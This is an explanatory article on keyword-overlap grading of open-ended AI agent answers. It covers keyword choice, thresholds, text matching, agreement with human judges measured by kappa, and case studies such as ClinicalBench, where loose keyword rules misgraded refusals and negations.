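# Keyword-overlap grading of open-ended agent answers: thresholds, synonym lists and agreement with human judges

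## How keyword-overlap grading works

Keyword-overlap grading is an automatic method for marking answers written in prose. An expert lists the words and phrases that a correct answer should contain, a program searches the answer for them, and the answer counts as correct if it contains enough of them. The method suits benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers on which developers compare AI systems. It is especially attractive for benchmarks that test agents, which are programs built around a language model that search files, run commands or query databases before they answer. An agent that has investigated why a website went down will usually return a paragraph or more, which a person or program then has to grade. Counting words takes almost no computation, and anyone can check a verdict by hand.

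A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. The equivalent for prose is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it repeats the reference answer word for word, and models seldom do that. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,000 questions from school and college tests to three older models and had people sort the answers by how they related to the reference. Exact match would have rejected more than four in five of the answers that the annotators placed in one of the correct classes. Only 111 of GPT-4o's 827 correct answers repeated the reference, compared with 84 of 532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 48 of 811 for Qwen3-8B.

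Open-ended questions also often leave unclear how much the answer should contain. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that turning multiple-choice medical questions into open ones removed the context that the options had supplied. Some answers fitted the open question but not the reading that the answer key assumed, and in 12 answers the mismatch was in a level of detail that the question had not specified. Another 14 had flaws in material that the question had not asked for. In two of these, the only flaw was a wrong term that the model offered as an equivalent of the right one. The answer key does not settle whether a right answer with a wrong aside should still count as right.

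Some designers avoid the problem by not asking for prose. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) tests agents on diagnosing outages by having them return identifiers of the faulty components. A root-cause diagnosis counts only if that set equals the true set, so an agent fails if it names a healthy component or misses a faulty one. This leaves little room for dispute over grades, but someone must give every possible cause an identifier beforehand. That is easier in a modelled system than in a real company, where the cause may be something nobody thought to catalogue.

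### The rule and a worked example

Keyword-overlap grading keeps the prose and simplifies the comparison.

1. An expert who knows the true answer lists *k* keywords. A keyword may be a single word or a phrase.
2. The program searches the answer for each keyword and counts the hits, *h*. A keyword counts once, however often it occurs. If the expert has also written a synonym list, any wording on it counts as a hit for its keyword.
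3. The program divides hits by keywords: coverage = *h*/*k*.
4. The answer passes if coverage reaches the threshold, here 0.5.

If there are four keywords, an answer passes if it matches at least two. Nothing else in the answer affects the verdict, including word order or a "not" before a keyword.

Suppose an agent has to answer the question "Why did the checkout service fail at 02:00?" for an online shop. The service keeps a limited number of open database connections, called the connection pool. Each request borrows a connection and then returns it. A new release of the service never returned its connections, so the pool ran out and requests timed out. The expert's keywords are *connection pool*, *exhausted*, *release* and *timeout*. The synonym list is empty for now, and the grading program ignores capitalization but otherwise requires each keyword exactly as written.

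| Answer | Keywords found | Coverage | Verdict | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The 01:50 release leaked connections until the connection pool was exhausted, and requests hit the timeout" | all four | 4/4 | passes | correct |
| B: "A new deployment never gave back its database connections, so none were left and requests hung" | none | 0/4 | fails | correct |
| C: "A network fault caused each timeout; the connection pool was healthy and the release played no part" | connection pool, release, timeout | 3/4 | passes | wrong |

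Answer B describes the same events as A, and an engineer could act on it just as quickly, but it uses "deployment" for "release" and "none were left" for "exhausted". Answer C gives the wrong cause and denies the true one, yet it gets three keyword hits because it mentions the things it rules out. No threshold can grade both B and C correctly, because C has the higher coverage and any threshold low enough to pass B also passes C.

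### Two kinds of error, and how to measure agreement

A false accept is a wrong answer that passes, like C. A false reject is a correct answer that fails, like B. False accepts raise a benchmark score and false rejects lower it, so the two can cancel out. In the checkout example, two of the three answers are correct, and the program also passes two. It therefore reports the same score as a perfect grader, 67%, although two of its three verdicts are wrong.

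Small formatting errors can cause false rejects. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared ways of prompting models on scientific tasks. In one set of fill-in-the-blank questions, some reference terms ended in a stray comma. The grader stripped several punctuation marks but not commas, so it rejected "evaporation" where the key read "evaporation,". Fixing this gave credit to 32 responses on 7 questions. The main comparison, between models with and without a profession-specific prompt, hardly changed (from −0.7 to −0.6 points), presumably because the comma had hurt every prompt about equally. A benchmark that reports absolute scores would have understated them.

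To find out how often a grader errs, researchers have people judge a sample of the same answers and compare verdicts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the two graders give the same verdict. It flatters a grader when one verdict dominates. If 90 of 100 answers are wrong, a program that fails everything agrees with the human 90% of the time without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p_o* for the observed agreement and *p_e* for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each grader hands out each verdict. Then

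kappa = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that marks every answer wrong has *p_o* = 0.9 and *p_e* = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. In the checkout example, the program's grades match the true grades on one answer of three, so *p_o* is 1/3. Two thirds of the answers are marked "correct" in each set of grades, so by chance the two sets would agree on "correct" in 4/9 of cases and on "wrong" in 1/9, which makes *p_e* 5/9. Kappa is therefore −0.5, worse than chance. These three answers were picked to show failures, so the result doesn't measure how well the method works in general, but the calculation is the same for a larger set.

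*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, had security analysts independently score the same agent reports against known findings. They agreed 94.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87, which implies that chance would have produced about 55% agreement. Even trained analysts sometimes disagreed, so human scores are not a perfect standard for evaluating a keyword grader.

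### Which answers the rule misjudges

Answers B and C are examples of broader types of answer. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes, which they illustrate with the request to name three cities in Europe. An answer is *alternative-correct* if it names three cities that are all different from those in the reference, *partial* if it names only two cities, *overinclusive-valid* if it also says where the cities are, and *overinclusive-invalid* if it adds a city outside Europe. The table lists all eight classes and the number of answers that annotators placed in each. Its last column is derived from the keyword rule, not measured.

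| Class | Meaning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Likely result under the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | repeats the reference | 111 | 84 | 48 | passes, rightly |
| equivalent | same meaning, other words | 268 | 232 | 296 | risk of false reject |
| alternative-correct | a different answer, also right | 235 | 102 | 242 | high risk of false reject |
| overinclusive-valid | right, with true additions | 213 | 114 | 225 | usually passes, rightly |
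| partial | only part of what the question requires | 37 | 251 | 73 | depends on which part |
| overinclusive-invalid | right, with false additions | 6 | 7 | 16 | usually passes |
| invalid | wrong | 123 | 206 | 91 | usually fails, rightly |
| contradictory | denies the reference or the question's premise | 6 | 3 | 8 | high risk of false accept |

B is an equivalent answer, and a good synonym list can catch many like it. Alternative-correct answers are harder to catch this way because they differ from the expert's answer in meaning, not just wording. A list of synonyms for "Paris" would not include "Lisbon", even if both were valid answers. To cover these cases, the expert would have to foresee every valid answer and write keywords for each.

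C belongs with the contradictory answers. A contradictory answer has to mention what it denies, so it includes some of the keywords. An answer that blamed a full disk for the checkout failure would be just as wrong, but it would probably contain none of the four keywords and so would correctly fail. The rule is most reliable when a wrong answer is off topic, and much less reliable when the answer discusses the right components but draws the wrong conclusion. That is a fairly natural mistake for an agent that has spent an hour reading the right log files.

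A plain count treats every keyword as equally informative, which can be a problem when grading partial answers. "The connection pool was exhausted and requests hit the timeout" has a coverage of 3/4 and passes, although it doesn't explain why the pool ran out. "The 01:50 release was faulty" identifies the cause but fails with a coverage of 1/4. Which answer deserves credit depends on what the expert wanted to know.

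The rule never penalizes extra material. This is right for true additions, because an answer does not become worse by also mentioning when the service recovered. But if A also falsely claimed that the release had deleted customer records, its coverage would still be 4/4.

On the questions that Yotkova and colleagues used, equivalent and alternative-correct answers together made up half of GPT-4o's answers, a third of Gemini's and slightly more than half of Qwen's. Contradictory and overinclusive-invalid answers never came to more than 24 out of 999. These figures are not error rates, because many equivalent answers will contain the keywords anyway and some plainly invalid ones will contain them by accident. Still, they suggest that false rejects are the greater risk for a bare keyword list on short factual questions. The balance may well differ for agents. The models in this test were told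 to answer concisely, in three sentences at most, which leaves little room for false additions, while an agent's incident report leaves plenty.

The same researchers also tested several older measures that score an answer by the words or word sequences it shares with the reference. They used a larger set of answers that a language model had written to fit each class. Two annotators relabelled 1,638 of these, with one annotator per answer, and kappa between the human labels and the model's was 0.779, high enough to treat the classes as meaningful. A sensible measure should give better classes higher average scores. Of the 25 pairs of classes with a definite order, BLEU put 14 in the wrong order, and ROUGE-L and METEOR each put 12 in the wrong order. ROUGE-L scored an equivalent answer (a complete paraphrase) above a partial one only 23% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

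Keyword coverage is related to these measures, but an expert picks the words that matter, and extra words carry no penalty. METEOR is the closest to it, since it gives most of its weight to how much of the reference the answer recovers. METEOR ranked true additions above partial answers 71% of the time, compared with 27% for ROUGE-L. A keyword grader will probably share METEOR's tolerance of long answers, but how much trouble it has with paraphrase will depend heavily on the synonym list.

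### Origins and close relatives

Teachers' software used keyword coverage well before there were agents to grade, though usually as only one part of a mark. *Text Similarity Analysis for Evaluation of Descriptive Answers* (Bahel and Thomas, 2021) describes a system for university exams in which the examiner enters the keywords that a student's answer must contain. The program accepts words of similar meaning and uses the same coverage formula to compute the share of keywords present. That share decides 10% of the mark. Similarity to a model answer, estimated by a neural network, decides 80%, and length and language decide 5% each. Answer B could lose at most a tenth of its mark for missing every keyword under this scheme, whereas it loses the whole mark under the benchmark rule.

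Bahel and Thomas tested their system on only four students, whom three professors also marked by hand. The system ranked the students in the same order as the first professor, but the other two ranked them differently. The professors' marks for one student ranged from 12 to 17. The test was too small, and keywords counted for too little of the system's mark, to show much about keyword grading. Al Mahmud, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *A Keyword-Based Technique to Evaluate Broad Question Answer Script*, relied more heavily on keywords, though they also checked grammar and spelling. They reported a precision of 0.91 on the scripts of 100 students.

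Early research on question answering introduced the use of word overlap to pass or fail an answer. In 2000, *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, by Breck, Burger and colleagues, described Qaviar, a program that passed an answer if it contained more than a preset share of the words in the answer key.

The combination of expert keywords, accepted synonyms and a pass mark of half is best read as a general design, not one benchmark's invention, and published graders vary its parts. LegalAgentBench, a set of legal tasks for agents, scores answers by keywords, and *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) reports the proportion of expected terms as a score. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), a test of models that interpret images, requires much less than half, accepting any one keyword from a list that people have checked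 and cleared of overly broad terms. That works when the answer is the name of an object, but it would not work for the checkout question, because the word "timeout" alone is not an explanation.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a stricter grader, which compares the whole answer with a short reference and requires a word-overlap score of at least 0.8. Missing words and surplus words both lower the score. An answer that contains the reference intact passes whatever its score, unless it is longer than five times the reference's length or the reference's length plus fifteen tokens (words or pieces of words), whichever is larger. The length limit stops a model from passing by copying out the entire source text, which plain coverage scoring would not prevent.

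Commercial tools for testing agents offer simpler versions. Mastra, a framework for building agents, includes a scorer that divides matched keywords by total keywords. According to Mastra's documentation, the scorer compares the answer with the user's input. No expert is involved, so a reply that only restated the user's question would score very well.

The keyword check in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, uses a list that the tester writes. The tester chooses either "Any", which requires at least one match, or "All", which requires every keyword to appear. Arize, which sells software for evaluating AI applications, offers the same choice through a "Require all" switch. For a list of *k* keywords, "Any" sets the threshold at 1/*k* and "All" sets it at 1, with no option in between. Copilot Studio's default pass score of 50 applies to a separate check that compares the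 meaning of the answer with an expected one, according to Microsoft's *Choose evaluation methods*.

"Any" makes good sense when the entries are several phrasings of one idea, because the list then works as a set of synonyms for a single keyword. If the entries are separate parts of an explanation, "Any" passes every answer that mentions even one of them. On the checkout question, "Any" would pass A and C, "All" would pass only A, and B would fail under both.

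## Choosing the keywords

In the checkout example, the expert's choice of four keywords largely determined the grades before any agent had answered. Building such a list requires deciding who writes it, what source they use, how many entries it needs, whether the entries should be words or phrases, and whether some should count for more than others or be compulsory.

### Who writes the list, and from what

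The most mechanical way to choose keywords is to take them from the data that the agent has to search. *LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 300 tasks on Chinese law, which agents solve with 37 tools, mostly look-ups in tables of companies, courts and law firms. For each task, the designers chose a chain of tool calls that leads to the answer, ran it, and extracted the keywords from the results. GPT-4 reworded the questions so that they didn't reveal the chain, and annotators then repeated the tool calls to check the answers. One task gives a company's registration code and asks for the total amount at stake in its spending-restriction cases. The agent has to find the company's name, look up four cases and add the amounts, which come to 3,546,224 yuan. Such a figure is a good keyword because an agent is very unlikely to produce it without completing these steps.

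The benchmark has separate keywords for the final answer and for the intermediate steps. Write *K_i* for the set of keywords of task *i* and *M_i* for those that appear in the model's output. The score for the task is

*s_i* = |*M_i*| / |*K_i*|,

where the bars mean "number of". If *K_i* holds only the answer keywords, *s_i* is the success rate. If it holds the answer keywords and the intermediate ones together, *s_i* is the progress rate. Both are plain coverage, averaged over all tasks with no threshold. GPT-4o's best success rate of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that it solved 79% of the tasks, since a half-complete answer adds half a point.

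Adding the intermediate keywords changed the ranking. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, but GLM-4-Plus had a higher progress rate. Li and colleagues conclude that GLM-4-Plus completed more of the intermediate steps. But the program looks for the intermediate keywords in the answers too, so GLM-4-Plus may just have included more of its working there. An agent that looked up the right district but didn't mention it gets no credit for that step. A pass/fail grader should keep such keywords out of the main list.

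Keywords can also come from a textbook. In *Assessment of the efficacy of ChatGPT responses to bacterial species-specific questions*, Dinasha, Nissanka and colleagues (2026) asked two older ChatGPT models 18 questions about each of 15 bacterial species, in three wordings from plain to technical. They listed the terms they expected based on a medical microbiology textbook, had a clinical microbiologist review the lists, and converted the share of terms in each answer to a mark from 0 to 5. An answer with 5 of 12 terms would get about 2.1 if the conversion is proportional. A mark of 0 meant "inaccurate", 1 to just under 5 "mixed or incomplete", and exactly 5 "accurate", so an answer effectively needed every listed term to count as fully correct. Clinical microbiologists then checked whether these labels fitted the content.

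An answer with none of the expected terms is labeled "inaccurate" whether it is false or only worded differently. An answer with one of 12 terms scores about 0.4, which falls in a gap between the bands and has no label. By this measure, 56% of the newer model's answers were accurate and 43% were mixed or incomplete, but some of those 43% may have been fully correct answers that lacked a term.

The older model's average mark rose from 3.08 on the plainest wording to 4.46 on the most technical. Dinasha and colleagues conclude that precise questions get more accurate answers, but add that earlier questions in the same session may have helped the model with later ones. A technical question also shows the model which vocabulary to use. "How do you identify *Streptococcus*?" leaves room for a looser reply than a question about laboratory methods for diagnosing *S. pyogenes*, so the keyword list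 and the question need to be written together.

*A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* uses manually written keywords for 50 questions from Japan's school curriculum, each to be answered in about 100 Japanese characters. For "What is superconductivity?" the required terms are "temperature", "resistance", "zero" or "0", and "magnetic". The rules combine terms with AND and OR, so either way of writing zero earns the same credit. Most questions weight all terms equally, but a few give some terms more weight.

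A longer answer can fit more keywords, so the designers also penalize length. The program cuts an overlong answer at every length *I* from 100 characters upward, computes the share of terms in what remains, and multiplies it by 1 − (*I* − 100)/50. It keeps the highest result. Suppose the first 100 characters contain three of four equally weighted terms, which gives 0.75. If the fourth term ends at character 110, cutting there raises the score to 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If it ends at character 113 or later, it doesn't raise the score. An overlong answer never scores less than its first 100 characters would, but the factor reaches zero at 150 characters, so terms after that point add nothing.

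The benchmark's scores for 50 models had a correlation of 0.99 with ratings from GPT-4o, which served as a model judge (a language model that grades answers). For 37 models, the correlation with two Japanese leaderboards was above 0.7. These figures offer limited support for keywords because keywords make up only a third of the score. The rest comes from comparing short character sequences with a large set of reference answers. The correlations also compare averages for whole models, which can agree closely even when many individual verdicts differ.

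On the keyword part alone, the designers' sample answers score 1.000, but the reference answers average 0.505. Three language models wrote the reference answers, and the designers removed those with detectable errors. The remaining answers may omit half of what matters, or the keyword list may reflect what a few people thought worth mentioning.

### What one expert leaves out

Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, measured how much experts differ when they answer the same question. Three experts answered a questionnaire on each of 24 research papers bearing on whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. On multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three agreed 92% of the time. Their free-text answers overlapped much less, especially on a study's methods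 and limitations. The experts had picked out different valid points rather than contradicting each other.

The researchers then compared four language models with the experts on 75 free-text cases, using GPT-5 to rate overlap from 0 to 4. The models' answers overlapped more with the three experts' combined answer than with single experts' answers, but the two comparisons used different scoring instructions, so the size of the gap means little. A more informative check by hand found that in 51 to 62 of the 75 cases, depending on the model, the answer included something that the paper supported but no expert had listed. Invented or distorted points appeared in at most seven cases. A grader built from one expert's list would have given no credit for the supported additions.

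Pooling several experts' lists can make grading worse, because each answer is then checked against a longer list. Suppose three experts each list four keywords, one shared by all and three of their own. The pooled list has ten keywords, so each expert's own answer would cover only four of them and fail at a threshold of 50%. Pooling helps identify what correct answers *may* contain, but the final list should include only what a correct answer *must* contain. If an answer needs any one of several valid points, they can be joined by OR in a single entry. Some entries should also be removed, because experts stray from the question too. Some experts in the study described results when asked about methods.

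*SLR-Eval* (2026) takes its grading criteria from a much broader source than one expert. Its agents review 58 proposed software designs, and model judges grade the reviews against a rubric, a list of criteria that are each judged met or unmet. The criteria come from public discussions in which the projects' own maintainers criticized the proposals. An average discussion has 15 reviewers and 94 comments. The designers still assume that an agent may spot a real flaw that no reviewer raised, so points that match no criterion are left unjudged. Points that meet a criterion earn credit, and points that contradict one lose credit.

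The keyword rule also ignores points that aren't on the list, but it then marks an answer "wrong" if its coverage falls below the threshold. A keyword benchmark could borrow from *SLR-Eval* by adding a third verdict. If an answer has low coverage but makes a specific claim that the list doesn't address, a person should review it before it counts as a failure.

### When the key is wrong

A keyword list can also accurately reflect a reference answer that is wrong. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) generated tasks by letting agents work with live online services and recording the successful runs. Annotators who reviewed one model's results on 750 of these tasks judged 99% of the questions valid, but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Their agreement about the reference answers was moderate (0.65 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa), so the 79% figure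 is approximate.

Not every flawed reference answer would produce a wrong verdict, since a partly wrong reference can share most of its keywords with the right answer. The wrong verdicts mainly lower the scores of good models, because weak models fail most hard questions anyway and a growing share of a strong model's failures come from errors in the key. Kamiński and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the agent's actions instead of its final answer.

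A correct answer key can also go out of date. When the researchers repeated recorded tool calls, only 33% of those that completed returned the same result. The share was 90% for software developers' tools and 19–25% for scholarly and government search services. Almost all the other calls still worked but returned something different. The designer of a benchmark on live data therefore has to store a copy of the data with the key or write a new key for each run.

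### How many keywords, and how long

The 300 legal tasks have 2.14 answer keywords on average, but tasks that ask for a written legal document average 10.25 and those that need three steps average 1.20. At least four in five of the three-step tasks therefore have just one keyword. With a single keyword, coverage is either 0 or 1, so every threshold gives the same verdict. If a task has several keywords, the number of them affects how easily an answer passes.

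The number of keywords should depend on the content of the answer. A single fact needs one keyword, and an explanation needs one for each part that a correct answer can't leave out. Adding keywords to reach a round number mostly adds words that correct answers will omit.

Short entries match more easily, including by accident. "Pool" alone would match a pool of job applicants. Long phrases can miss an answer that words the same idea slightly differently. For example, "connection pool exhausted" would not match answer A, which contains "connection pool *was* exhausted". Names and fixed technical terms work well as phrases because writers seldom alter them, but anything that reads like part of a sentence is best split into separate keywords.

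Splitting a phrase into separate keywords loses the relation between the words. An answer claiming that a superconductor's resistance rises as its magnetic field falls to zero contains "resistance", "magnetic" and "zero", but is wrong. Joining the terms with AND doesn't help, because AND only checks that they are all present.

### Weights

If some keywords matter more than others, they can be given more weight. *SLR-Eval* gives each criterion and each group of criteria a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Three language models proposed the weights independently, and all three agreed in only 48% of cases. The disagreement hardly affected the ranking of the 23 agents, since the ranking with uniform weights had a rank correlation of 0.993 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order.

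That is a good argument for equal weights on long lists when the aim is to rank systems. The typical task in *SLR-Eval* has 28 or 29 criteria, so no single weight has much influence. The argument is weaker for a list of four keywords with a pass mark. In the checkout example, if "exhausted" counts three times as much as each other keyword, answer C, which wrongly blames the network, covers 3/6 and still passes. If the word counts four times as much, C covers 3/7 and fails. When one word decides the verdict like this, making it compulsory is simpler and more honest.

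### Topic keywords and claim keywords

Which keyword should be compulsory depends on whether it is a topic keyword or a claim keyword. A *topic keyword* names something that any answer to the question is likely to mention, whether right or wrong. A *claim keyword* expresses part of what the correct answer asserts. Anyone investigating the checkout failure will write about timeouts, and most will mention the latest release, if only to rule it out. "Release", "timeout" and "connection pool" are therefore topic keywords. Only "exhausted" is a claim keyword, and it is the one keyword that C lacks.

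Topic keywords often come straight from the question. One legal task asks which courts are in the same area as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court, and one of its two answer keywords is the name of that court. An agent that only repeats the question has a coverage of 1/2, enough to pass at a threshold of 50%. In an example from Kamiński and colleagues, the agent has to compare the finances of three companies, and its final message must contain "Apple", "Microsoft", "Google", "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet". Four of these keywords are in the request, and none of the six shows how any company is doing. This does little harm in their benchmark because five other checks test whether the agent fetched the right data, but the keyword list would be nearly worthless on its own.

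One claim keyword may not be enough either. Suppose a new wrong answer to the checkout question, D, says, "A burst of traffic exhausted the connection pool, and requests hit the timeout." D correctly says that the pool ran out but gives the wrong cause. The pool ran out because the release never returned its connections, and the original list has no keyword for that cause, which adding "leaked" would supply.

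| List (at least half the keywords required) | A, correct | B, correct | C, wrong | D, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four keywords | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Original four, "exhausted" compulsory | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| "Leaked" replaces "timeout"; "leaked" and "exhausted" compulsory | passes | fails | fails | fails |

The last version rejects both wrong answers, but it still rejects B, which describes the leak in other words. No choice among these keywords will change that without a synonym list. Compulsory keywords make the problem worse, because an answer that lacks one fails however many others it contains. They are safe only when the expert has thought hard about other ways to express the same claim.

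### Drafting and piloting a list

The following procedure combines the safeguards above with two checks that the designers of these benchmarks ran on their own keys.

1. **Fix the facts and the question together.** Save a dated copy of the data that the answer depends on. Word the question so that it asks for everything the list will require, such as the root cause as well as the symptom.
2. **Get several independent answers.** Ask two or three experts to answer in prose before they see each other's work, then have each mark the words that express something essential.
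3. **Merge and prune.** Keep what every correct answer must contain, join alternatives with OR, and check each entry against the source. When two researchers reviewed the 1,709 draft criteria for *SLR-Eval*, they changed or removed 24% of them. One that they dropped had required a mechanism that the maintainers had only suggested.
4. **Separate topic from claim.** Delete any keyword that appears in the question, unless a correct answer would be incomplete without it. For each one left, imagine a competent but wrong answer. If that answer would probably contain the word, it is a topic keyword and should not be able to carry a pass.
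5. **Grade the answers whose verdict is already known.** The reference answer should score 100%, and each expert's answer should pass. The text of the question should fail, as should a few plausible wrong answers written for the purpose. Kamiński and colleagues ran a similar test on their 750 tasks and found 104 whose own recorded solution didn't meet all the requirements. Agents passed 12% of those tasks, compared with 55% of the rest.
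6. **Try the list on real answers.** Collect a few dozen from several models and have an expert read them without seeing the scores. Look closely at keywords that every answer contains, which separate nothing, and at those that none contains. No agent met 36% of the criteria in *SLR-Eval*. A criterion like that may be hard or it may be unfair, and only reading the answers will tell.
7. **Freeze the list.** Record why each keyword is there, and stop editing before the scored run. Anyone who adjusts the list after seeing which models fail is partly choosing the ranking.

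## Detecting a keyword in an answer

Once the list is final, a program searches each answer for its keywords. The checkout grader only ignored capitalization, but most graders also clean up the text in other ways. Cleaning helps the grader accept more correct answers, but nearly every step also creates some unintended matches or loses some correct ones.

### Matching the text

The program should apply the same cleaning steps to the keyword and the answer, because cleaning only one can prevent identical words from matching. The table shows the common steps, with keywords in italics.

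| Step | What it repairs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-casing | "Timeout" matches *timeout* | "it" matches *IT*, the department |
| Deleting punctuation | "time-out" matches *timeout* | "connection-pool" turns into "connectionpool" and misses *connection pool*; "1.5" turns into "15" |
| Replacing punctuation with spaces | "connection-pool" matches *connection pool* | "time-out" turns into "time out" and misses *timeout* |
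| Stemming (cutting words down to a root) | "exhaustion" matches *exhausted* | "an exhaustive search of the logs" matches *exhausted* |
| Substring search (letters count even inside a longer word) | "timeouts" matches *timeout* | "unavailable" matches *available*; "100" matches *10* |
| Whole-word search | "unavailable" no longer matches *available* | "timeouts" no longer matches *timeout* |
| Letting the words of a phrase stand apart, in any order | "pool of each connection" matches *connection pool* | "the connection worked but the thread pool was full" matches *connection pool* |

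The program can handle hyphens by trying each word with the hyphen removed ("time-out" becomes "timeout") and with it replaced by a space ("connection-pool" becomes "connection pool"), then accepting a match on either. False matches from stemming are harder to prevent. In the checkout list, *release* means a new version of the software, but after stemming it also matches "the service released every connection", which means there was no leak.

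Substring search is riskiest with short keywords. For example, "no" occurs inside "diagnosis", so a medical grader using substring search would wrongly detect a denial in many answers. Whole-word search avoids this, but it needs stemming or a list of word forms to match plurals and past tenses.

Numbers need their own matching rule because they can be written as words or digits. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on older and newer designs of the same sites, includes a question about how many sound bars a shop sells for under $150. The reference answer is "Two", so a literal search would reject "2". A small table that converts number words to digits solves this.

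Simple matching can work very well on short answers. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), a study of attacks that feed false information to models, graded factual answers by substring search and found no errors in the 200 verdicts it checked by hand. The models followed an instruction to answer briefly, and a wrong answer was usually a completely different name, such as "Birmingham" instead of "York" for Judi Dench's birthplace. Zero errors in 200 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, but few benchmarks need better than that. An agent's incident report is much longer than these answers, which leaves more room for matching errors.

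### Presence is not assertion

None of these steps helps with answer C, which passed by naming things only to rule them out ("the connection pool was healthy and the release played no part"). The keywords really are there, and the error lies in counting them as claims. Several kinds of sentence contain a keyword without asserting it:

- **Negation:** "The connection pool was not exhausted."
- **Attribution:** "Some suspected a leak." The answer reports a suspicion without endorsing it.
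- **Contradiction:** "The pool looked exhausted. In fact it was half empty."
- **Hypothesis:** "If the release had leaked connections, memory use would have risen."

A rule that cancels a hit when "no" or "not" comes shortly before the keyword catches "not exhausted" but misses C, where the pool is described as "healthy" and "no part" comes after "release". The rule also cancels correct hits, such as *release* in "There is no doubt that the release leaked connections".

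Sometimes the correct answer is negative. One task in *TimeWarp* asks for the name of an article that doesn't exist, and the reference answer is "No such article exists". If the keyword were *no*, the reply "No idea" would also pass.

### ClinicalBench

These errors are serious in medicine, where "denies chest pain" and "has chest pain" call for different treatment. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) contains 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. The answers depend on whether a condition is present or ruled out, current or past, and the patient's own or a relative's. Stinard compared Claude Opus 4.6 answering alone with the same model given labelled facts from the records.

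The automatic grader searches for whole words, but many of its keywords are shared across a category of questions. For the 90 questions on uncertainty, family history and conditional statements, it does not use the reference ("gold") answer, and any answer that contains a word from the category's list can pass. The list for conditional statements includes "if", "pending" and "depending", so "Call the ward if you have questions" would pass.

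For another 100 questions, on current and past conditions, the grader looks for words such as "current" or "resolved" without checking how the answer uses them. If the reference lists a condition as "currently active", the reply "NOT FOUND IN CURRENT RECORDS" passes because it contains "current".

Refusals caused similar trouble. Stinard started with substring search and then switched to matching whole words, but replies such as "insufficient information in the notes" still passed if they contained a listed word. The final version fails an answer that contains a phrase like "cannot determine", unless it also makes a clinical claim, and applies stricter keyword rules to questions about sequence and change. Regrading the same answers with these revisions cut the score of the model alone from about 50% to 21.8%, and that of the retrieval system from about 76% to 68.5%. The gap between the two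 grew from about 26 points to 47.

The grader still marked some refusals correct. A third system, which looked up facts without using a language model, replied "No relevant knowledge graph edges found" to more than 98% of the questions. Because "no" is on the negation list, the system scored 99.1% on the 110 negation questions. It scored zero on all the others, for an overall score of 27.2%. This is higher than the 21.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored answering alone, although Stinard puts the system's true accuracy at 0%.

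#### Why the grader was mostly too strict

Stinard, an emergency physician, marked 240 answers to 120 of the questions without being told which system had written each one, and found that the program's errors were mostly false rejections despite the loose rules. The program agreed with the physician on 130 answers, was too strict on 97 and was too lenient on 13, which gives the reported ratio of 7.5 to 1. Kappa was only 0.18.

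Stinard attributes 63% of the false rejects and 85% of the false accepts to faulty reference answers. The software that generated the references treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, whereas doctors often use the phrase for a continuing illness. But faulty references don't explain why the grading program tended to be too strict. For the 106 answers with a correct reference, the published percentages work out to 68 agreements, 36 false rejects and 2 false accepts.

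Partial credit explains some of the gap between the physician and the program. The physician could rate an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the published counts fit the ratings only if "partly correct" counts as a pass. On that basis, the physician passed 164 of the 240 answers, while the program passed 79. The physician rated only 108 as fully correct, so the program would look much less harsh if only fully correct answers counted as passes.

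Vocabulary is another cause. On conditional statements and family history, the program wrongly rejected 65% of the answers and wrongly accepted none. Like answer B in the checkout example, the model's answers were often sensible but contained none of the listed words.

The pattern reversed on questions about what had changed between two hospital stays, where the program was too lenient in 8 of 30 verdicts and too strict in 2. It passed all 15 of the retrieval system's answers, although the physician judged none of them fully correct. The answers contained the right kinds of words, but the program couldn't check the comparison between the stays. The physician also found every reference answer in this category defective.

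#### Keywords, physicians and a model judge

Stinard also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers as a model judge, and recruited two outside physicians to mark a smaller sample.

| Grader | Questions | Model alone | With retrieval | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 400 | 21.8% | 68.5% | 46.8 |
| Model judge | 400 | 28.5% | 57.0% | 28.5 |
| Keyword program | 120 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 44.2 |
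| Physician, fully correct only | 120 | 27.5% | 62.5% | 35.0 |
| Physician, including partly correct | 120 | 52.5% | 84.2% | 31.7 |
| Majority of three physicians | 50 | 40.0% | 64.0% | 24.0 |

The retrieval system scores higher in every row, but the gap is largest with the keyword program. The program penalizes the model without retrieval for admitting that it lacks information. It also rewards the retrieval system for repeating the category in its answers, as in "Current state: ...". The keyword scores are therefore a poor guide to how much retrieval helps, even if they get the direction right.

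The human results have weaknesses too. Stinard built the retrieval system. One of the two outside physicians found a gap of only 2 points, and the two agreed with each other only modestly (kappa 0.36).

The model judge agreed with the physician on 57% of a pilot sample of 30 answers, compared with 47% for the keyword program. The difference is three answers, far too few to show that the judge is better. The judge was also the same model that wrote the answers, and it used the same faulty references as the keyword program.

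### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

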